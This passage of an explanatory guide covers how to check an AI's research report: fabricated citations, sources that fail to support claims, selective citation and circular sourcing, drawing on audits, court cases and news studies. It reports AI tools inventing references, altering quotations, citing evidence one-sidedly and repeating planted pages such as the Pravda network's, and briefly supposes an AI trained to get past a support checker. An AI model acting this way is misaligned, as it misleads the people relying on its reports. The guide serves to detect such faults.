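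The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, and fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44). However, the method assumes that ordinary errors stayed constant. If authors began citing more works that catalogues miss, some of the excess would be unrelated to AI. Other features of the method lower the estimate. It counts only titles that cannot be found, so it misses real titles with invented authors, fabricated titles that enough later papers have repeated, and real papers cited for claims they never made.

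Moderators and journals catch few fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues found that fabrications were about 4.5 times as common in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators as in accepted ones. But moderators do not check reference lists, and the team estimates that 78.8% of the fabricated citations submitted to arXiv get through. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and 85.3% of those references remained. Some were probably real works, since the method cannot tell which unmatched references are fabricated. Still, few journal editors or reviewers seem to look up references. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

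Even 1.91% is far below the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues measured for 2026 models working from memory. Many authors do not take references from an AI, and those who do may discard some of the bad ones before publishing. The person judging the report on additive Q has no author to filter the references, so the 35.3% figure is more relevant unless the AI looked its sources up.

### Conferences and courts

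Smaller audits can check suspicious references by hand and identify particular fabrications. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from the computational linguistics conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The number of papers with at least one non-existent reference rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, applied a stricter test to papers on computing education, counting a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches failed and some detail in it was provably false. At the field's largest conference, they confirmed 3 fabrications in 2025 and 17 in 2026, the latter in 2.3% of that year's papers. Bienz and colleagues found no fabrications in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, across 13 of the 353 papers.

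Lawyers have also cited sources that AI made up, and this has drawn more publicity. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer over a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, admitted that it had put AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

A few months later, another fictitious case came before the same court (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). A senior prosecutor's record of the reasons for continuing to prosecute a child referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist. The prosecutor said the citation was an error for *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision, but the child's lawyers replied that the principles in the record could not be found there either. The court did not explain how *R v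 J* got into the record, so this is not an established case of AI fabrication.

The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference, because the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and they could work that out themselves. The person reading about additive Q cannot work out a trial's result that way.

Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a list of UK cases involving possible fake citations, knew of two or three in February 2025. By October 2026 the list had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). It includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that inclusion does not show that anyone used AI. About 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers, but these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes.

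### Looking a reference up

A judge with one doubtful reference can do what these auditors did, on a small scale:

1. Search for the exact title in a broad index such as Google Scholar, Crossref or OpenAlex, and in PubMed if the subject is medical.
2. Follow the identifier, usually a DOI (a permanent code that publishers attach to an article), and see whether it leads to the same title.
3. Compare all the authors, the journal and the year with the publisher's own record.
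4. If the title does not turn up, search for a distinctive phrase from it, then for the first author's list of publications.
5. Go to the journal's contents for that volume and look at the pages cited.

Checking the cited pages can be decisive. One reference in Denny and colleagues' collection supposedly began on page 36 of a conference's proceedings, but no article begins there. A failed search alone is much weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in papers from computer science conferences, and people then spent about a month checking them. About half (1,301) were real academic works, another 490 were things like websites, and only 739 were invalid. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in 10% of the papers their software flagged, but in 77% of the flagged papers with four or more references that failed to match.

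When a search fails to find a reference, the probability that the reference is fabricated depends heavily on where it came from. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search fails for 98% of fabricated references and 2% of real ones, a likelihood ratio of 49. In a journal where one reference in 500 is fabricated, a failed search raises the probability of fabrication only to about 9%. If the reference comes from a model that fabricates one in three, a failed search raises it to about 96%. The origin of the reference still matters over a wide range of search failure rates. Someone who cannot find an AI's source should look further, and can reasonably ask the AI for the document and give the citation no weight until it arrives.

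Asking another AI model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time. On average, the models classified 38 correctly, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing. The caveat about the third-party search service applies here too, and a model that opens the publisher's page should do much better.

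A search result alone is not enough to show that a source is genuine, because anyone can write a paper to match a citation. One title that Bienz and colleagues looked up existed only as a file on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. The file was unfinished, with empty figures, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the submission deadline for the conference paper that cited it. The person checking therefore needs a record from a publisher or library.

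If the article on additive Q turns out to be fabricated, the judge should undo any increase it caused and go back towards 0.2. The fabrication is hardly evidence against the claim, since a model working from memory also invents references for true claims. But it means the AI was probably not looking things up, which is a good reason to examine the encyclopedia entry and the medical society's statement more closely.

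### How many references to check

A longer report might have 40 references, and a busy judge will want to check only some. Suppose 2 of the 40 are fabricated and the judge picks n of them at random. The chance of missing both is

(40 − n)/40 × (39 − n)/39.

For n = 5 this is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 0.76, so the judge finds at least one fabrication only 24% of the time.

| References checked | Chance of finding at least one |
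|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 31 | 95% |

Checking a small sample works much better when a report contains many fabricated citations. If 10 of the 40 were false, checking 5 would find at least one 78% of the time. If only one were false, checking 5 would find it one time in eight. The audits suggest that affected papers usually have a few false citations or only one, at least among published papers. Zhao and colleagues found the increase mostly in papers with a few unmatched references among many good ones, and about nine in ten of the affected papers in Xu and colleagues' audit had only one invalid citation.

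Finding no fabricated references in a sample should therefore reassure the judge only a little. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the report has two fabricated references or none. After the judge confirms that 5 references exist, the probability that the report has two fabricated ones is still 43%, and after 20 it is 20%.

The choice of which references to check has to be random, or at least unknown to the AI beforehand, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues' conference organiser picked a requirement at random. If a judge always starts at the top of the list, false references at the bottom are less likely to be caught. But random sampling treats all references alike, when one may support the main claim and another a passing remark. It makes sense to check every reference the conclusion depends on and to sample from the others.

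Software can remove much of the need to choose which references to check. Bienz and colleagues' program looks up every reference in a paper without using AI and leaves an average of 5 to 10 for a person to check by hand. For additive Q, the judge doesn't need a program, because checking three sources takes a few minutes.

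## Checking that the source says what it is cited for

Even if the article, the encyclopedia entry and the medical society's statement on additive Q all exist, any of them may lack the finding that the AI attributes to it. Such misattributed citations are harder to catch than fabricated ones because a search for the title finds a real source. The judge has to open the source and compare it with the claim.

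### How a real source can fail a claim

The table gives six invented versions of the article on additive Q. The AI cites each one as evidence that additive Q raises the risk of kidney stones.

| Problem | What the article contains | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work | A trial of a different additive | The title or abstract |
| Opposite finding | People who ate additive Q had fewer kidney stones | The abstract |
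| Weaker finding | Rats that ate very large doses had more kidney stones | The abstract or methods |
| Altered quotation | "May raise the risk", which the AI quotes as "raises the risk" | A search for the exact words |
| Quotation out of context | "Additive Q raised the risk", followed by "but not once we allowed for age" | The surrounding paragraph |
| Contrary sources left out | A sound trial that found an increase, although three other trials found none | The other trials |

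A careful reader of the article could catch the first five. The last is invisible in the article itself.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In one case from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), Radio France staff asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini based part of its answer on a Radio France programme, but its link led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Gemini also added words to a quotation from the programme and did not mention that the programme was satire.

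Other cases are less obvious. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a ChatGPT answer that gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when the figure covered the UK alone. In another answer, ChatGPT said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when its source suggested he lacked preparation. Perplexity, an AI search tool, found nothing about the alleged salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

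A claim can also be false when its source is cited correctly. Microsoft's Copilot gave NATO's membership as 30 and accurately cited a 2023 article, but NATO had 32 members by the time of the answer. Anyone judging a claim therefore has to check the source's date as well as its contents.

### How often scholars get it wrong

People misreport their sources too, so a fair standard for an AI is the error rate in human work. Medicine has the most thorough measurements of that rate. Researchers sample references from published medical papers, read the cited works and count how many do not support the claims they are cited for. They call each use of a source a "quotation", whether or not it has quotation marks.

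Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of quotation accuracy covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way, and 8.0% seriously so. In one serious error, a paper stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited did not mention the syndrome. In a minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the original described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some secondary quotations, in which a paper cites, for example, a review that repeats a finding instead of the study that produced it.

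Ten years earlier, the same researchers had published a much higher estimate of 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Many of the original studies divided errors by the number of references, which makes the rate look too high because a paper often cites the same reference several times. The new analysis divides by the number of quotations, and estimates that number where a study did not give it. When Baethge and Jergas applied this method to their 28 earlier studies, the old estimate fell to 17.0%. They found no trend over the roughly four decades that the data cover, so the lower estimate does not mean that scholars have become more careful. Mogull (2017) had already made a similar correction in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* and arrived at 14.5%.

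Rates in individual studies varied widely around this average. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a similar new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Papers in prestigious journals did only slightly better. Deciding whether a quotation is wrong takes some judgement, but pairs of raters agreed fairly well in the seven studies that reported agreement.

Most of these errors probably come from haste, misreading, or revisions that leave a reference beside the wrong sentence. But in an earlier study by Baethge, only 5% of the wrong quotations were negligible for the message of the paper. Such errors also limit what the judge can learn from the article on additive Q, because even if the AI reports the article perfectly, the article's own account of earlier research may be wrong.

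### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures describe how well a report's citations support its statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose an AI's report contains 20 statements that need support and 30 citations for them. The citations fully support 12 of the statements, and 24 of the citations are sound. Recall is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 24/30, or 80%.

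Precision and recall can change independently. If the AI deleted the six bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%, because eight statements would still lack full support. Some of those eight may have no citation, and others may have one that supports only half of the sentence. A judge who opens a few links and finds that they support the claims has tested precision, but may not notice how much of the report lacks support.

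The medical studies measure something close to precision. Their figures imply that about 83% of citations in medical papers are sound, or 92% if only serious errors count.

### Measured rates for AI tools

For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of them. The problem could be that the cited source did not support a claim, that the answer gave no source, or that it described its sources wrongly. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

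These are rates per answer, so a single bad claim in a long answer could count against it. The assistants were also told to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which may have made the task harder than ordinary use. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies treat their work. The products do seem to be improving, though. The share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first round of tests to 37% in this one.

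Citation accuracy varies widely, even among research tools that run many searches and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and research agents and found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. Rao and colleagues report a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 94% for Claude with search. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a medical evaluation called SourceCheckup found that answers with working links were not always fully supported.

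In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in three leading open-source research systems, each of which divides the work among several AI agents. Some agents search and summarise, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

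Information degraded as it passed from one agent to the next. Hirsch and colleagues found a fault in 3.8% of cases when an agent in AI-Q copied an excerpt from a single document, and in 70.8% of the sentences another agent wrote when it combined several documents into notes. In about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, an agent wrote something that its own material did not support. In the rest, the material supported the sentence, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the material had no citation to begin with. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, 95% of the errors were unsupported content. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it.

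Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Orchestrator reads excerpts from sources instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction not to use information without a citation | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The standard errors are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the gains in recall are only slightly larger than the uncertainty. Precision is close to the human figures from medicine, although the comparison is rough because an AI model did the grading and the subjects differ. Recall is much lower. A judge who follows a link in such a report will usually find something relevant, but about a third of the statements that need support are not fully supported.

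### What an unopened citation is worth

A judge who does not open the article on additive Q should allow for the chance that the AI has misreported it. Suppose a trial finds an increase in kidney stones 80% of the time if additive Q is harmful and 5% of the time if it is harmless. These figures are invented but typical of what researchers aim for. The likelihood ratio of a positive trial is then 80/5, or 16, so a judge who reads the article and sees the increase can raise the probability that the additive is harmful from 0.2 to 0.8.

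Now suppose that the judge sees only the AI's citation, and that in 20% of cases the AI would cite the article as showing an increase whatever the article contained. If additive Q is harmful, the chance of seeing the citation is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2, or 0.84. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.24. The likelihood ratio falls to 3.5, and the judge's probability that additive Q is harmful should rise only to about 0.47. If the 20% is replaced with 8%, the rate of serious errors in medical papers, the probability is about 0.62.

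So a fairly small rate of misreporting removes much of the value of a good trial. False reports are common compared with the 5% of trials that go wrong by chance, and the judge cannot tell the two apart without opening the article. If the judge spends a few minutes reading it and finds that the trial showed no increase, the probability should drop sharply, to about 0.05.

### Quotation marks and the Delaware brief

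Software can determine whether a quotation matches its source word for word. Debate researchers use this to give judges verified quotes, which are passages that a trusted program has matched to the source. An exact match is useful, but a dispute in a Delaware court shows how little it proves.

In January 2026, lawyers in a case about legal fees filed a brief that one of them had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the other side reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyers filed a corrected version the next day, but the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote in its order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), that counsel had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

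For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people with a duty to act for others, such as company directors) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. Counsel had told the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit, and in the order the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, found no such principle in it.

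A program that checks only quotations would have flagged the original brief and passed the corrected one. The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but still misled readers about the law, and they could no longer catch the error by checking quoted words against the source. People judging an AI that paraphrases its sources have the same problem.

In November 2026 the court ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $2,500. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The firm avoided a penalty because it already had a written policy and training. The problem also occurs outside Delaware. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania counted eight places in a single motion where lawyers cited authorities that did not support the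 point, cited authorities from the wrong jurisdiction or quoted inaccurately.

### Checking support with software

To catch a false paraphrase, someone has to compare meanings. Researchers now often give this job to a language model. Hirsch and colleagues' version of the check works roughly like this:

1. The model goes through the report sentence by sentence and sets aside those that need no citation.
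2. It works out which citations belong to each remaining sentence, since one reference may cover several.
3. The software retrieves the text of the cited documents.
4. The model decides whether that text entails the sentence, meaning that anyone who accepted the text would have to accept the sentence too.
5. The share of sentences that pass is the citation recall.

Hirsch and colleagues took the documents from the systems' own logs. An outside judge usually has to download the pages again, and may run into a paywall or find that a page has changed.

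The model also makes mistakes. To measure them, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences by hand, using six categories such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations". The software, which traced each sentence to the material its agent had received, chose the same label as the students 76% of the time. With so few sentences, the true figure could be from about 63% to 86%. Some mismatches were probably about the type of error, so the software may do better at judging only whether a sentence has support. The students sometimes disagreed too, and a third student had to settle their differences.

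Suppose, again with invented figures, that a checker passes 90% of supported sentences and 20% of unsupported ones. If 80 of a report's 100 sentences are supported, it passes 72 of those and 4 of the others, so about 95% of the sentences it passes are supported. It rejects 24 sentences, a third of which are supported. If only 60 are supported, 87% of the sentences it passes are supported. A rejection is therefore a good reason to open the source, and a pass is less reliable when fewer of the AI's sentences are supported. A pass is even less reliable if a developer has trained the AI to get past that checker.

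### Accurate citations and missing sources

Checking a statement against the sources the AI cites cannot detect selective citation, in which the AI reports those sources accurately but leaves out conflicting ones. Baethge and Jergas point out that the medical studies do not measure this either.

Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of additive Q, each with the same error rates as before. If the additive is harmless, the chance that at least one trial finds an increase by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An AI can search all 20 and cite a positive one to support the claim. Every sentence in its report may be true to the source, and its recall and precision may both be 100%.

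The citation means very little to a judge who knows that the AI searched in this way. The AI would almost certainly find a positive trial if the additive were harmful, and would have a 64% chance of finding one if it were harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6 instead of 16, and the probability of harm rises from 0.2 to 0.28 instead of 0.8. If the other 19 trials found nothing, they would almost prove that the additive is harmless, because a harmful one would have produced about 16 positive trials.

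An AI that selects evidence to serve a goal is the extreme case, but milder forms of selection seem to be common. Venkit and colleagues found that search engines and research agents frequently gave one-sided answers to questions on which people disagree. The research agents sounded less overconfident, but their answers were still highly one-sided. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each claim to specific evidence in a way that exposes contradictions "rather than smoothing them away". That would help people judge the claims, as long as the agent records the contrary sources it found.

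The judge can also look for evidence the AI did not cite. For additive Q, the most useful source is a systematic review, in which researchers set out their search in advance and include every trial that meets their criteria. If there is none, the judge can search for the additive's name without "kidney stones", or with words such as "no effect", and see whether the AI's article is typical of the results.

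## Tracing several sources back to their origin

Suppose the judge has opened all three sources on additive Q, and each states that the additive raises the risk of kidney stones. The encyclopedia and the medical society may both have relied on the article, so the three sources may not be independent. Circular sourcing is when several sources seem to confirm a claim but derive from one another or from a single origin. A judge who misses it can become far too confident in the claim.

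### What agreement is worth

The judge began with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose each source is four times as likely to report the finding if it is true as if it is false. If the three sources reached the finding separately, the judge multiplies the odds by 4 three times, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If the editors and the society copied the article, the judge multiplies by 4 only once, which gives even odds, or 50%.

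The likelihood ratio of the second source depends on what the judge has already learned from the first:

When two sources report the same claim, the likelihood ratio for the second report, given the first, is P(second reports the claim, given that the claim is true and the first reports it) ÷ P(second reports the claim, given that the claim is false and the first reports it).

A source that copies another repeats its claim whether the claim is right or wrong. The probability that they agree is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the copy adds no evidence. Independent sources can also agree often. Two good trials of a harmful additive will usually both find harm, because both detect the same effect. They count as separate evidence as long as an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely.

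The mistake grows quickly with the number of copies. If ten websites repeat the article and the judge treats them as ten separate sources, the judge will calculate odds of about 262,000 to 1 when the odds should be even.

In what psychologists call the illusion of consensus, people find a claim repeated from one source as convincing as one that several sources reached independently. The illusion shrank in experiments described in UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) when researchers told people that the sources had used different data and methods. So readers can account for sources' dependence on each other when someone points it out, but a plain list of references doesn't show it.

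### Whether a follower's agreement ever adds weight

A source that copies another only some of the time can still add no evidence by agreeing with it. Suppose an encyclopedia repeats 80% of a journal's true findings and 80% of its false ones. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so a finding's appearance in the encyclopedia gives no extra reason to believe it. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Its agreement adds weight only if it is more likely to follow the first source when that source is right than when it is wrong. According to Goldman, this can happen if the second source has its own route to the fact, such as a separate experiment, or if it starts from the first source's report but looks for objections that the first source never considered.

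In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one, but Chad copied from Beth. Most people would count this as one against one. Jennifer Lackey challenged this view in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013), and Barnett sets out her challenge and answers it.

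Lackey thinks the weight of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied Beth's answer. If he checked the answer, or at least considered whether Beth was reliable, his agreement adds something. If he copied blindly, he was not thinking rationally, and that alone is enough reason to give his opinion no weight. Lackey concludes that we don't need a special rule that dependent opinions count for nothing.

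Barnett replies with an example in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts and say it is male. Dawn judges by its head movements and says it is female. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies a method, reasons irrationally, or copies anyone else. An outsider should still think the two answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree once they used the same method. Barnett's rule is that an opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the earlier opinions could have predicted it with certainty.

 

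In practice the two sides are close. Barnett agrees that Chad's answer adds weight if he sometimes catches Beth's mistakes. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. His agreement raises the odds that Beth is right from 5:1 to 10:1. If he had solved the problem alone, with the same accuracy as Beth, his agreement would have raised the odds to 25:1. Checking someone's work adds some evidence, but less than solving the problem afresh. The judge has to decide whether the editors and the medical society would have repeated the article's finding if it had been wrong.

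### How a claim comes to look confirmed

In July 2008 a student in New York edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also call it the Brazilian aardvark, a name the student had made up. Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014, in "How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark". British newspapers began using the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them, the *Telegraph*, as evidence for it. A reader who followed the reference would have found a real article in a national newspaper that made the same claim. The name even became partly true, because some people now use it, but repeating a false claim about a risk of kidney stones cannot make the risk real.

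Scientists can produce the same effect without a prank. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that β amyloid builds up in muscle fibres and injures them in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. β amyloid is a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules, and collected every statement of the claim and the 675 citations offered to support it. A colleague checked the data extracted from 17% of the papers.

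The citations formed 220,553 supporting chains, each leading from one paper to another. Greenberg then picked out the ten most authoritative papers, using a method like the one search engines apply to web pages. All ten endorsed the claim, but only four reported data on whether the molecules were present in patients' muscle. All four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

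Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Nobody had refuted the six papers, but other authors mostly ignored them. They received 6% of the 214 citations to original data, while the papers with supportive data received 94%.

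Much of the claim's spread came through reviews. One review, which contained no data on the claim, lay on 63% of the chains, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. The claim also grew stronger as papers cited one another. One paper proposed that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it to support the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Another paper found no β amyloid in three of five patients and a little in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supporting chains.

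Greenberg studied a single claim, chosen because it mattered for treating patients, so we cannot tell from the figures how common the pattern is. The figures also do not show that the claim is false. In a simulation where every supportive paper also acknowledged the critical findings, five of the six neglected papers gained authority too, which suggests that researchers should have been divided over the claim.

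### What AI adds

Language models make copying easier to do and harder to notice. In October 2025 Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of his company xAI. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Grok also assembles the citations, and readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit. Masnick (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April*, describes Grokipedia as a copy of Wikipedia with material added by the model.

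*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia and found that they share 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. Grokipedia cites twice as many sources, but a lower share of them are reliable by the standards of Wikipedia's editors. A reader who finds the same fact in both may therefore have found one entry and its rewritten copy. But Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grokipedia with finding details in the far corners of the internet, so some of its facts did not come through Wikipedia.

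A copied error can also remain after the original is corrected. Masnick, citing an investigation by the website Lawfare, reports that Grokipedia stopped accepting updates in April 2026 and still did not mention SpaceX's June stock market launch when the investigators checked. Monakhova (2026), writing on the Russian site rb.ru, reports that updates have since resumed. An error that Wikipedia's editors fixed in May could have stayed in Grokipedia for months and looked like independent confirmation.

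Chatbots have cited Grokipedia, which adds another source to trace. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026) names ChatGPT and Gemini. That record is an AI-generated summary of a press article, so it does not independently confirm the article's claims.

Grokipedia appears to supply a small share of AI systems' citations. In early 2026 it supplied one or two in every ten thousand of ChatGPT's citations, according to an estimate by the marketing firm Profound that Storyboard18 reported. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* reports that AI systems cite Wikipedia about 70 times as often as Grokipedia. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* describes a surge in Grokipedia's visibility followed by a steep fall in the spring of 2026. These firms sell or report on search marketing, and their counts depend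 on which questions they track.

Fabricated references can gather real citations. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not link to any real publication, with a steep rise since 2024 in all four archives they studied. Authors and software often copy from earlier reference lists, and developers train new models on the same papers, so new models can end up suggesting fabricated references. A high citation count therefore does not show that a work exists or that anyone has read it.

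Some people plant false claims. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described writing a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with Germain in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the chatbots had no other source to compare the page with.

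The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Researchers have called the network's practice "LLM grooming", on the theory that the sites exist mainly to supply text to language models.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov and colleagues dispute the size of the effect. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attribute most of those references to data voids, meaning questions on which reliable outlets have published little. NewsGuard's test used different questions, including some that presumed the false claim or asked for an article promoting it, which probably raised its figure. Neither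 test shows what the network's operators intended. An obscure food additive is closer to a data void than a major war is, so someone judging the additive Q report has more reason to worry about planted pages than these averages suggest.

Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health, research and regulators' sites rose in ChatGPT's American citation rankings while explainer sites fell. This should shorten the chain from a cited page back to the original source. But most answers to free users who had not logged in involved no search, so those answers had no sources to trace.

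### Following the chain back

The judge can trace the three sources in this order:

1. Find the sentence in each source that states the finding, and see what it cites.
2. Open the cited work and repeat the step until reaching someone who observed something, such as the team that counted the kidney stones. A review or a news report is a stop on the way.
3. Compare the wording. An unusual phrase that appears in two sources suggests that one copied it.
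4. Compare the mistakes. If the article misprints the number of participants as 1,240 when the trial's registration says 1,204, and the society also gives 1,240, the society almost certainly relied on the article.
5. Compare the dates. No source can derive from a later one, and the earliest appearance of a claim is often close to its origin. Randall found no mention of the Brazilian aardvark online from before the edit of July 2008.
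6. Check whether two original papers describe the same patients.
7. Count the origins instead of the documents.

For additive Q, the answer could come out in several ways. The table keeps the likelihood ratio of 4 for each origin.

| What the judge finds | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate studies | 64 | 94% |
| The society relied on a second trial, and the encyclopedia copied the article | 16 | 80% |
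| The society checked the article and would have caught a false finding half the time, and the encyclopedia copied it | 8 | 67% |
| Both copied the article | 4 | 50% |

Often a source cannot be traced to its origin, because an encyclopedia entry gives no reference or a society does not publish its reasoning. Suppose the judge thinks there is an even chance that the encyclopedia copied the article. An entry written independently would report the finding 80% of the time if the finding were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Given that the article reports the finding, the entry then has a 90% chance of repeating it if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The entry's likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, well below the 4 of an entry known to be independent, and it raises an even chance that the finding is true only to 60%.

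Tracing three sources might take an hour, whereas Greenberg had to search hundreds of papers to map the citations behind one claim. A judge can save time by asking the AI where each source got the finding. The answer is still only the AI's word, but the judge can open the pages it names. The judge can also reasonably stop once the remaining uncertainty would not change the decision.

Shared wording is becoming a weaker clue that two sources have a common origin, because a language model can restate an article without repeating a phrase from it. Copied mistakes and oddly specific numbers probably survive rewriting better. Two studies with separate data can still share a flaw, for instance if both teams used the same faulty test.

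Following citations backwards can also miss evidence against a claim. A reader starting from a typical paper in Greenberg's network would have reached the one laboratory's supportive results but seldom the six papers that disagreed, because other papers almost never cited them. As with selective citation by an AI, the judge has to search separately for papers that disagree, then count the origins on both sides.

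## Weighing reference works and expert consensus

Suppose the judge traces the sources on additive Q and finds that the encyclopedia's editors relied on the article, while the medical society's committee reviewed the evidence itself. The judge must still decide how far to trust an encyclopedia on such a question and how much a committee's agreement adds.

### What a reference work adds

An encyclopedia or a drug handbook has some advantages over an AI's answer. Editors check entries before publishing them or, on Wikipedia, readers can correct them afterwards. People have used the work for years and reported its mistakes, so it has the kind of track record that Goldman advises novices to look for. Its writers also weren't trying to win the present argument, though an AI may have picked the entry because it supports the AI's claim.

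The best-known measurement of accuracy dates from 2005, when the journal *Nature* asked specialists to compare Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica articles on 42 scientific subjects without telling them which was which. They found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica disputed the method, and both works have changed a great deal since. The comparison also covered subjects that interest many readers. Far fewer people have probably checked an entry on an obscure food additive for mistakes.

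Reference works can also be out of date. An entry last revised in 2022, for example, cannot include a trial from 2025.

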